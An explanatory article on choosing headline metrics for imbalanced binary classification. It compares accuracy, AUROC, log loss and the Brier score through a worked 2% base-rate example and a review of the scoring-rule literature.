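# Log loss, AUROC and accuracy as headline metrics for imbalanced classification

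## Three ways to score a classifier when one class is rare

Binary classification is the task of sorting cases into two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, or fraudulent and genuine card payments. A *positive* is a case that has what the classifier is meant to detect, and a *negative* is a case that lacks it. Developers train a model on cases whose class they already know, then check it on a *test set* of known cases that weren't used in training. The share of positives in a population or a test set is its *base rate*. Statisticians call a base rate far from one half *class imbalance*. The positives are very often the rare class, because people build classifiers to look for things that are hard to find.

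Most classifiers give each case a *score* as well as a yes-or-no decision. The score is higher the more the case resembles a positive, and developers often intend it as a probability. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper that proposes a new metric for rankings, groups existing metrics by whether they apply to yes-or-no decisions, the order of the scores, or the scores read as probabilities. Accuracy measures decisions, AUROC measures order, and log loss measures probabilities. Each is commonly used as a *headline metric*, the one number by which people compare models and announce a result. When positives are rare, the best model can differ depending on which of the three is used, even in a small invented example.

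### One test set and three models

Take a test set of 1,000 cases with 20 positives, a base rate of 2%.

The *constant model* gives every case a score of 0.02, regardless of what is known about the case. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) call this the trivial or null model in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, and include it in every class of models they consider.

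The *calibrated model* assigns 40 cases a probability of 0.30, and 12 of them (30%) are positive. It assigns the other 960 a probability of 0.0083, and 8 of them (0.83%) are positive. This match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

The *overconfident model* sorts the cases into the same two groups but gives each of the 40 a score of 0.90 and each of the 960 a score of 0.001. Read as probabilities, these scores add up to about 37 expected positives, but the test set has 20.

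Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The constant model is calibrated, since 2% of the cases are indeed positive, and *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from tree-based classifiers, warns that uninformative probabilities can achieve a small calibration error. The constant model lacks *discrimination*, the separation of positives from negatives by their scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note that a model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. The overconfident model is an extreme case of the first, and the constant model is an extreme case of the second.

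### Accuracy: decisions at a threshold

To get from scores to decisions one needs a *threshold*, the score at or above which a case counts as positive. Every case then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the *confusion matrix*:

| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Score below the threshold | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

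Several ratios come out of these four counts. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that land in the two correct cells:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

*Recall*, also known as sensitivity or the *true positive rate*, is the share of the actual positives that the model flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of the actual negatives that it flags by mistake. *Precision* has a different denominator, the flagged cases, and is the share of them that really are positive:

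$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Accuracy is the metric many people encounter first. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, have a built-in scoring method that most commonly returns accuracy, according to the library's *Metrics and scoring* guide. The usual threshold is 0.5, which gives the fewest errors on average if the scores are correct probabilities and both kinds of error count the same.

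At a threshold of 0.5, the constant model flags nothing. It gets the 980 negatives right and the 20 positives wrong, for an accuracy of 98.0%. The calibrated model's highest score is 0.30, so it also flags nothing and has the same confusion matrix and accuracy. Both models have a recall of zero, and their precision is undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

The overconfident model flags its 40 high-scoring cases, which yields 12 true positives and 28 false positives. It misses 8 positives and correctly leaves 952 negatives unflagged. Its recall is 12/20 (60%), its precision is 12/40 (30%), and its false positive rate is 28/980 (2.9%). Its accuracy is 964/1,000 (96.4%), lower than that of a model that never flags anyone, because flagging the 40 cases corrects 12 errors and makes 28 new ones. Flagging a group of cases raises accuracy only if more than half of the group is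 positive.

The calibrated model's accuracy is lower only because of where the threshold is set. If its threshold is lowered to 0.30, it flags the same 40 cases, with the same four counts and the same 96.4% accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure how far a score lies from the threshold. As *LxCIM* points out, a wrong decision counts the same whether its score was 0.51 or 0.90.

### AUROC: the order of the scores

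The *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, avoids the choice of a single threshold by covering all of them. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. It starts at (0, 0), where the model flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. The calibrated and overconfident models each have one point in between, at the threshold that separates the 40 cases from the 960, where the false positive rate is 0.029 and the true positive rate is 0.60. The constant model gives every case the same score, so it flags either every case or none, and its curve is the straight diagonal.

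*AUROC* is the area under this curve. It also has a meaning that requires no geometry. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the score of the random positive and $s_{-}$ that of the random negative. On a test set, one computes the AUROC by pairing every positive with every negative, awarding 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averaging the points. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain this method to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using the example of a single reader who rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. With 51 abnormal and 58 normal patients, there are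 2,958 pairs. These earn 2,642 points, for an average of 0.893, which is exactly the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined with straight lines.

The invented test set has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. Under the constant model all of them are ties, and the AUROC is 0.50. For the calibrated model the count goes as follows:

- The positive wins when it is one of the 12 in the high group and the negative is one of the 952 in the low group: 11,424 pairs.
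- The two tie when both are in the high group (12 × 28 = 336) or both in the low group (8 × 952 = 7,616): 7,952 pairs, worth half a point each.
- The positive loses when it is one of the 8 in the low group and the negative is one of the 28 in the high group: 224 pairs.

The total is 11,424 + 3,976 = 15,400 points, and 15,400/19,600 is 0.786.

The overconfident model's AUROC is again 0.786 because every pair comes out as before. For example, 0.90 beats 0.001 just as 0.30 beats 0.0083. Any change to the scores that keeps their order and their ties leaves the AUROC the same. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would put even a woman at extremely high risk below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery, but it would not change the AUROC.

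A related curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is the *AUPRC*. Software often estimates this area with *average precision*, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall since the next higher threshold, then adds up the products.

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

$R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$th threshold. The calibrated and overconfident models have the same average precision, 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.188, because average precision also depends only on the order of the scores. For the constant model it is 0.02, the base rate.

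### Log loss and the Brier score: the probabilities themselves

*Log loss*, or cross-entropy, starts from the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a positive that is the score $p$, and for a negative it is $1 - p$. The loss on one case is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and log loss is the average over all $N$ cases, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

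$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

Lower log loss is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true outcome gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, 0.1 gives 2.303 and 0.001 gives 6.908. A probability of zero gives an infinite loss, so researchers often clip the probabilities to keep their averages finite. *RCProb* sets a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which caps the loss on a single case at about 34.5. Log loss is a *strictly proper scoring rule*: its expected value is lowest only when a model reports the true probabilities.

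The sums over the 1,000 cases show where each model incurs its loss. The high group is the 40 cases that the calibrated and overconfident models single out. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| Summed loss | 12 positives, high group | 28 negatives, high group | 8 positives, low group | 952 negatives, low group | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 46.9 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 19.2 | 98.0 |
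| Calibrated | 14.4 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 7.9 | 70.7 |
| Overconfident | 1.3 | 64.5 | 55.3 | 1.0 | 122.0 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives log losses of 0.0980, 0.0707 and 0.1220. The overconfident model does better than the calibrated one on the 12 positives it gave a 90% chance of being positive and the 952 negatives it gave a 0.1% chance, which lowers its total loss by about 20. But it does worse on the 28 negatives it gave a 90% chance, which add 2.3 each to its total, and the 8 positives it gave a 0.1% chance, which add 6.9 each.

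The *Brier score* is a strictly proper scoring rule too, with a gentler penalty. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score gives each case a penalty of at most 1. The constant model scores 0.0196, the calibrated model 0.0163 and the overconfident model 0.0308. The 28 false alarms, each with a penalty of 0.81, make up nearly three quarters of the overconfident model's total.

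Brier scores in different papers can differ by a factor of two because the score has two definitions. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which gives twice the value of counting only one. Some papers still do this, including *RCProb*, though scikit-learn describes the halved version as the usual one for two classes. The 1950 paper also contains an early version of the constant model. In an example with ten forecasts, it rained three times, and Brier observed that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to state a 30% chance of rain every time. That scores 0.42 on the original scale, or 0.21 on the halved scale used here. The actual forecasts in the example scored 0.19 on the original scale.

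### Where the metrics disagree

| Model | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98.0% | 0.50 | 0.0980 | 0.0196 |
| Calibrated | 98.0% | 0.786 | 0.0707 | 0.0163 |
| Overconfident | 96.4% | 0.786 | 0.1220 | 0.0308 |

The calibrated model is first or tied for first in every column, so a developer could pick it using any of the four metrics on this test set, though sometimes only by breaking a tie. On accuracy, it ties with a model that uses no information about the cases, even though the calibrated model gathers 12 of the 20 positives into a group of 40 cases. On AUROC, it ties with the overconfident model, which gives that group a score of 0.90, although only 30% of its cases are positive and the calibrated model scores it 0.30. A reader who saw only the column with the tie could not tell the tied models apart.

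Log loss and the Brier score both differ for each model, and the constant model does much better than the overconfident one on both. A *skill score* makes the margin easier to read. It is the share of a baseline's loss that a model removes, calculated as one minus the ratio of the model's loss to the baseline's. With the constant model as the baseline, the log-loss skill is 0.28 for the calibrated model and −0.24 for the overconfident one. The negative score means that, by log loss, the overconfident model's probabilities are worse than predicting the base rate for everyone.

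AUROC ranks those two models in the opposite order, with 0.786 for the overconfident model and 0.50 for the constant one. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) treats a high AUROC with a poor log loss or Brier score as a sign that a model ranks correctly but is badly calibrated, which developers can often fix after training. The ranking is useful even before that fix. An inspector with time to check 40 cases could take the overconfident model's high group and find 12 of the 20 positives. The constant model scores every case the same, so the inspector would have to pick 40 at random and would find 0.8 positives on average.

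## The case for log loss

Many classifiers report a probability, and advocates of log loss hold that a metric should give its best score when that probability is the true one. If a different probability scores better, developers who use the metric to choose models will choose those that report it instead of the true one.

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, whose *Rational Decisions* (1952) proposed a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005, journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery trace both the logarithmic score and the general idea of a proper scoring rule back at least that far. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), their work completed a mathematical description of all such rules that McCarthy had begun in 1956. The newest full statement of the case is *A Consequentialist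 Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025, revised March 2026), by Flores, Schiff and colleagues. They argue that a metric should judge a classifier's probabilities across many decision thresholds, because the people who use it often don't know the right threshold in advance.

Gneiting and Raftery's theory covers every strictly proper scoring rule, and Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score as well as log loss. Arguing for log loss therefore also requires a reason to prefer it to other strictly proper scores.

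### Why the true probability scores best

Let $q$ be the true probability that a case is positive and $p$ the probability that a model reports. The loss is $-\ln p$ with chance $q$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ with chance $1-q$, so the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives the slope:

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as $p - q$. The expected loss therefore falls while $p$ is below $q$ and rises once $p$ is above it, which puts its only minimum at $p = q$. If $q$ is 0 or 1, the minimum is still at $p = q$, and the expected loss there is zero. Log loss is therefore strictly proper for a yes-or-no outcome. The Brier score is also strictly proper, because its expected value is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, and the first term is zero only at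 $p = q$.

The average absolute gap between probability and outcome, which is the Brier score without the squaring, seems a natural score but fails this test. Its expected value is $q + (1-2q)p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$ for any $q$ below one half. A developer who ranked models by it would prefer one that gave every rare event a probability of zero. Accuracy has a milder defect, because other reports can score as well as the true probability but not better. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.5, reports of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.49 all have an expected accuracy of 98%. AUROC ignores the base rate, so Fissler and colleagues conclude that it cannot be a proper scoring rule for a binary outcome.

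Gneiting and Raftery show how much the choice between proper and improper scores can matter, using 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each record held five computer forecasts, made 48 hours ahead, and the pressure that followed. The five forecasts agreed too closely, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars when the typical error of their average was 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of five into a bell curve, multiplied its width by an adjustable factor, and looked for the factor with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the curves. Under two improper scores, which simply reward a high probability at or near the observed pressure, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have narrowed already overconfident forecasts to near-certainty.

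### The excess loss as a divergence

Subtracting the lowest possible expected loss, $L(q)$, from the expected loss of a report $p$ leaves the price of reporting $p$ instead of the truth:

$$L(p) - L(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the true distribution to the reported one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The remaining term, $L(q)$, is the *entropy* of the outcome, the expected loss even when the reported probability is exactly $q$. For $q = 0.02$ the entropy is 0.0980, which is why the constant model in the invented example has that log loss.

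The divergence also explains the other gaps in that example. The overconfident model predicts 0.90 for a group in which 30% are positive, which adds 1.03 to the loss per case, or 41.3 over the 40 cases. In the large group it predicts 0.001 where 0.83% are positive, which adds only about 0.010 per case but 9.9 over the 960 cases. Together these account for the 51 points by which its total loss exceeds the calibrated model's. The constant model's total loss is 27 points higher than the calibrated model's, entirely because it does not separate the two groups.

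Log loss therefore penalizes poor calibration and poor discrimination in the same unit. Flores and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over the usual advice to report AUROC alongside a separate calibration error, because they say nobody has a principled way to add the two together. In their study of breast cancer risk, a logistic regression that used breast density had an AUROC of 0.606, against 0.574 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost nevertheless had the lower log loss, 0.155 against 0.156. When they split the log loss into its parts, XGBoost was much better calibrated and only slightly worse at discrimination. A gap of 0.001 is a weak reason to choose either model, but the example shows how better calibration can outweigh worse discrimination in log loss.

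### Likelihood, code length and betting returns

A model's *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the observed outcomes in the test set. Total log loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so the model with the lowest log loss is the one under which the observed outcomes were most probable. Maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a logistic regression, amounts to minimising log loss on the training data.

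If two models were fixed before anyone saw the test cases, the difference in their total log loss is the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the ratio by which the data should shift a person's odds between them. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. In the invented example, the difference is 27.3 in favour of the calibrated model over the constant one, a Bayes factor of more than 700 billion. A difference in Brier score has no such interpretation, and Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the logarithmic rule is the only one consistent with this way of weighing forecasters.

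In information theory, log loss is the length of a message. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, so dividing log loss by $\ln 2$ converts it into bits per case. Sending the 1,000 labels of the invented test set as plain zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits. A code built on the constant model's probabilities takes about 141 bits, compared with 102 for the calibrated model and 176 for the overconfident model. The divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the code was built on the wrong probabilities.

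Gneiting and Raftery also mention that log loss can be interpreted through gambling returns. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that are fair at the 2% base rate, so a winning bet returns 50 times the stake on a positive and 1.02 times the stake on a negative. For each case, a gambler divides all available money between the two outcomes in proportion to a model's probabilities. The money is then multiplied by the model's probability for the actual outcome, divided by the bookmaker's. After 1,000 cases, the logarithm of the factor by which the money has grown equals the constant model's total log loss minus that of the gambler's model. Betting with the calibrated model would multiply the starting money by the same 700 billion as before, while betting with the overconfident model would leave less than a ten-billionth of it. A gambler whose model gives an outcome zero probability bets nothing on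 it and loses everything if it occurs, which corresponds to an infinite log loss.

All these readings depend on logarithms turning products into sums. Because the loss on each case depends on that case alone, an analyst can calculate the average log loss separately for each hospital or month, and those averages, weighted by number of cases, add up to the overall average. AUROC doesn't split this way, because the pooled figure also compares positives from one hospital with negatives from another.

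Error bars are also simple to compute. Fissler and colleagues mention an ordinary t-test for comparing two models' average scores, which needs only the difference in loss on each case. Between the constant and the calibrated model, the average difference is 0.0273, with a standard error of 0.0098. This is much less overwhelming than the Bayes factor of 700 billion to one because the two measure different things. The Bayes factor compares how well the models predicted these particular 1,000 outcomes, whereas the standard error estimates how much the gap would vary from one test set to another, which is a lot when there are only 20 positives.

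### Log loss against the Brier score

Everything in the proof holds for the Brier score too, so advocates of log loss need a reason to prefer the logarithm. For rare events they point to what each score charges for a wrong probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.02:

| Reported probability | Extra log loss | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.00036 |
| 0.06 | 0.019 | 0.0016 |
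| 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.0064 |

If a patient's true risk is 2%, a prediction of 0.001 understates it twentyfold. This raises the expected log loss 42% above its minimum of 0.098, but raises the expected Brier score less than 2% above its minimum of 0.0196. Larger understatements add little more to the Brier score, since even a prediction of zero adds only 0.02², or 0.0004. Among 100,000 patients with a 2% risk, about 2,000 would fall ill. A model that gave each of them a risk of 0.001 would predict only 100 cases, yet its Brier score would be nearly the same as that of a model that predicted 2%.

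The two scores also rank the reports differently, with the Brier score placing 0.001 above 0.06 and log loss placing it below. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the general point that strictly proper scores can rank competing forecasters differently when none of them is perfect.

The reason for the difference shows up in an approximation. When $p$ is close to $q$, the extra log loss is roughly

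$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

The numerator is the extra Brier score, and the denominator is twice the variance of the outcome. The denominator is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.039 at $q = 0.02$. The same small error therefore counts about 13 times as much in log loss at a 2% risk as at a 50% risk, whereas it counts equally at both in the Brier score. Whether it should count more at low risk depends on the decisions made from the predictions. Log loss gives extra weight to decisions in which one kind of error does far more harm than the other.

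The choice between log loss and the Brier score tends to matter less when the predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Bickel looked at five years of a Stanford exam, scored logarithmically, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. Rescoring the exam with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, gave nearly the same ranking of students, with a rank correlation of 0.991. Bickel also reports an older experiment by Staël von Holstein in which 72 people forecast stock prices. The agreement there was looser, with a correlation of 0.864 over ten sessions. Neither study involved a rare positive class, so they give little reason to expect similar agreement in the situation in the table.

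### Sensitivity near zero

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998) objected in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that log loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If a case turns out to be positive, the log loss of a model that assigned it a probability of one in a million is 6.9 higher than that of a model that assigned it one in a thousand, although both probabilities are very low. Their Brier scores differ by 0.002.

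Selten also set out a neutrality condition, which Bickel explains. It requires the expected penalty for reporting one distribution when another is true to stay the same if the two are swapped. Log loss violates this condition. The penalty is 0.041 for reporting 0.001 when the truth is 0.02, but 0.016 for reporting 0.02 when the truth is 0.001. Under the Brier score both penalties are 0.00036, and Selten proved that the quadratic rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality. People who screen for rare diseases may see no reason to want it, since overlooking a risk and exaggerating one have different consequences.

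Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, defended the logarithmic score by showing that it is the only one that meets three requirements: scores for separate forecasts should add up, the score should be strictly proper, and it should depend only on the probability given to what actually happened (*locality*). Benedetti also showed that, for forecasts of a single event, the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. If the logarithmic score is the more fundamental of the two, then the Brier score, which Selten defended against it, is mild near zero because of approximation error.

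Benedetti's derivation of log loss is weaker for binary classification. With three or more classes, locality rules out the Brier score, which also depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the classes that didn't occur. With two classes, one probability determines the other, so every score is local and locality no longer rules out the Brier score. The derivation still supports log loss for someone who wants a single rule for any number of classes. Otherwise, interpreting log loss as a likelihood gives a better argument, because it distinguishes log loss from the Brier score even with two classes.

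Selten's worry has some practical support, partly from Gneiting and Raftery. In their pressure forecasts, the best width factor under the logarithmic score was 2.41, higher than under the other three proper scores. They attributed this to a number of cases in which the five forecasts almost coincided, making the bell curve so narrow that it gave the observed pressure a tiny probability. The logarithmic score penalized those cases so heavily that widening every curve improved the overall score. They found another proper score less sensitive to such outliers and called it an attractive alternative.

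Something similar can happen in the invented test set. If the calibrated model had given one of its 8 low-scoring positives a probability of one in a million instead of 0.0083, its total loss would rise by 9, which would erase a third of its lead over the constant model. A safety engineer might want this penalty, because one in a million and one in 120 call for different precautions. But if the tiny probability is only a by-product of how the model computes its scores, and no one would act on it, a single case has distorted the comparison.

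### How often researchers report it

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, a large general machine learning conference; FAccT, which covers the fairness and accountability of automated systems; and CHIL, which covers machine learning in health care. They used a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, to determine from each paper's text whether it involved a binary classifier and to list the metrics it reported. A check of the identified papers with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the pattern, and the researchers spot-checked a handful themselves.

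| Share of papers with binary classifiers | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUPRC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUROC appeared in 78.8% of the relevant papers at CHIL, the health conference, and came second to accuracy at the other two conferences. Proper scoring rules were rare. The paper first gives figures that can be read as under 15% for the Brier score and under 5% for log loss, but later reports that proper scoring rules as a group appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

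The appendix doesn't settle which is right, because it gives no separate figure for either score. The language model was instructed to look for both by name, but neither was on the list of metric names it could use in its final summary. The list did include cross-entropy, which is the same as log loss, and mean squared error, which is the Brier score when the predictions are probabilities. Researchers also use both of these to train models, and in one spot-checked paper, mean squared error was arguably a training loss and not an evaluation metric. It is safe to say that few papers evaluate classifiers with proper scores, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

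Developers routinely train classifiers by minimising log loss and then often choose the final model by a metric with a fixed threshold, which the authors see as a mismatch. The survey documents what researchers report, pooled across all base rates, and it can't show how often log loss would have led them to choose a different model.

### When the most likely class is wrong

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, object that a proper score can rate a wrong answer above a right one. Their example has three classes, of which the second is correct. One prediction gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so its top class is right. Another gives 0.51, 0.49 and 0, so its top class is wrong. The second prediction nevertheless has the better log loss, 0.71 against 1.08, because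 it gives the correct class a higher probability. It also has the better Brier score.

They call a score *superior* if every prediction with the right top class scores better than every prediction with a wrong one, and they make log loss and the Brier score superior by adding a penalty for a wrong top class. They report that the penalised scores remain strictly proper. For a fixed penalty, this follows from Gneiting and Raftery's remark that sums of proper scores are proper. The penalty is a multiple of the error rate, which is proper, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score.

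With two classes, a wrong prediction can never have a lower log loss than a right one on a single case. The predicted class is right exactly when the model gives the true class a probability above 0.5, so every right prediction has a log loss below 0.693 and every wrong one has a log loss above it. But the two metrics can still rank models differently when averaged over many cases. A model that always gives the true class a probability of 0.51 is 100% accurate with a log loss of 0.67. A model that gives the true class 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.40 in the tenth is 90% accurate with a log loss of 0.10.

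The case for preferring the first of these models depends on someone acting at a threshold of 0.5, which is often the wrong threshold when positives are rare. In the invented test set, the calibrated model gives 12 positives a probability of 0.30. The penalty would count all 12 as mistakes, even though 30% is the correct figure for their group. Ahmadian and colleagues do find that models chosen by their penalised scores have higher F1, a metric that combines precision and recall. That could be expected, because F1, like the penalty, depends on decisions made at a threshold.

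### A number without a scale

A more practical complaint is that most readers find a raw log loss hard to interpret. An accuracy of 96.4% means that the model got 36 cases in 1,000 wrong, and an AUROC of 0.786 is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Whether a log loss of 0.0707 is good depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 50%, it would be very good, because the constant model scores 0.693. At a base rate of 0.1%, the constant model scores 0.008 without using any information about individual cases, and 0.0707 would be about nine times worse.

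For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of cases. Comparing log losses from two papers that used different test data can't show which model is better. Within one test set the ranking is sound, and a reader who also sees the constant model's log loss, or a skill score based on it, can tell whether the model with the lowest loss has learned anything useful.

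## The case for AUROC

AUROC can be interpreted without a baseline. It is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and uninformative scores get an expected 0.5. That 0.5 is the same at every base rate, whereas the constant model's log loss changes with the base rate.

AUROC can also evaluate scores that are not probabilities. It requires only that a higher score mean a more likely positive, so one can compare a paper checklist with a neural network on the same cases. Log loss makes sense only for scores intended as probabilities, which excludes many useful ones, such as a count of warning signs or the five-step ratings that Hanley and McNeil's radiologist gave to CT images. *LxCIM* adds that requiring probabilities narrows the choice of models a developer can use.

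AUROC also doesn't require the user to pick a threshold. In *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022) consider precision and recall good metrics for someone with a specific trade-off between false positives and false negatives in mind, but argue that evaluators often can't commit to one.

Another argument for AUROC is that it measures how well a model ranks cases, which is hard to repair. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that *isotonic regression*, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes, recovers the true probabilities if the ranking is the best possible. In the invented example, replacing 0.90 with 0.30 and 0.001 with 0.0083 turns the overconfident model into the calibrated one. Remapping scores can't make the constant model distinguish between cases, because that requires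 new information about them. However, the proof assumes the best possible ranking, and in practice recalibration requires cases with known outcomes, which may be scarce when positives are rare.

### Decisions under a budget

A fraud team may have the staff to check 40 payments a day, whatever the scores are. It checks the 40 highest-scoring payments, so its threshold is the score of the 40th. If a team can check $K$ cases, the expected number of positives it finds is the sum of the true probabilities of the cases it chooses. The best choice is therefore the $K$ cases with the highest true probabilities, and any scores that rank the cases correctly will select them.

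In the invented test set, checking the top 40 cases under the calibrated or the overconfident model finds 12 of the 20 positives, or 60% of them for 4% of the work of checking every case. Under the constant model, it finds 0.8 on average. A manager choosing between the constant and overconfident models would pick the overconfident one by AUROC but the constant one by log loss, and the team would then find one fifteenth as many positives.

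Ranking cases by probability is not enough when some have more at stake than others. Suppose the team wants to check the payments with the largest expected loss, which is the fraud probability times the amount. Under the calibrated model, a €100 payment in the high group has an expected loss of €30 and a €10,000 payment in the low group has one of €83, so the larger payment comes first. The overconfident model's scores give €90 and €10, which puts the smaller payment first. The manager who sets the budget also needs accurate probabilities, since the overconfident scores imply 37 positives when there are 20.

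A team that knows its budget can also measure performance more directly by counting the positives in the top $K$. AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 1. In this test set, a rate of 0.1 already means 98 false alarms, so nine tenths of that range is relevant only to teams that can handle more than 98. The budget argument for AUROC is strongest when the budget isn't known yet, or when many users with different budgets will share one model.

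Whether overall AUROC is the right measure also depends on whether all cases are ranked in a single list. Tafvizi and colleagues give a six-case example with three groups, each holding one positive and one negative. The model orders the pair correctly in two groups and wrongly in the third, for an overall AUROC of 8/9. Changing the third group's scores to correct its order can lower the overall figure to 7/9, because that group's negative now outscores positives in the other groups. The drop is a real loss if one team reviews all the cases in a single queue, but not if three hospitals each review their own patients. In that case, an AUROC computed within each hospital would be the better guide.

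### Guidance for medical models

The fullest recent recommendation to report AUROC is Van Calster and colleagues' *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025; preprint December 2024). It applies two tests to 32 measures. The first is whether a measure's expected value is best when the model predicts the true probabilities. The second is whether the measure has a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or evaluating decisions with misclassification costs properly included. Seventeen measures pass both, including AUROC, log loss and the Brier score. Fourteen pass only one, and F1 fails both.

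Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when positives are rare. Critics say that a high AUROC can hide how hard it is to get acceptable precision and recall together, and that it leaves out the costs of errors. Van Calster and colleagues reply that a measure of discrimination was never meant to include costs, which depend on the decision, whereas the rarity of an outcome is a property of the population. They also reject AUPRC, the usual substitute, partly because it varies with the base rate. They concede that no value of AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

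This argument is about what AUROC is for, and their case study can't test it on rare positives. The study uses ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. It does show why they wouldn't report AUROC alone. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.911, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Recalibration removed that shortfall and cut the total log loss from 370 to 337, but the AUROC stayed at 0.911.

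They therefore recommend reporting four things together:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which sets observed frequencies against predicted probabilities
- a measure of clinical usefulness such as *net benefit*, which credits true positives and deducts a weighted charge for false ones, plotted over a range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for positives and negatives

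They rate log loss "not inadvisable, but not essential either", because it mixes discrimination and calibration, which they would rather inspect separately, and because its values have no intuitive meaning. But they also say that strictly proper measures of overall performance become more useful for choosing between models. Model choice was not their main subject, though people use headline metrics for it. So the guidance is good support for including AUROC in a report on one medical model, and much weaker support for ranking several models by AUROC alone.

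### In what sense AUROC is proper

Van Calster and colleagues call AUROC *semi-proper* because no other scores have a higher AUROC on average than the true probabilities, but many have the same one. Strictly, a scoring rule applies to one prediction at a time, and AUROC is defined only for a set of predictions, so the term applies more loosely to AUROC than to log loss.

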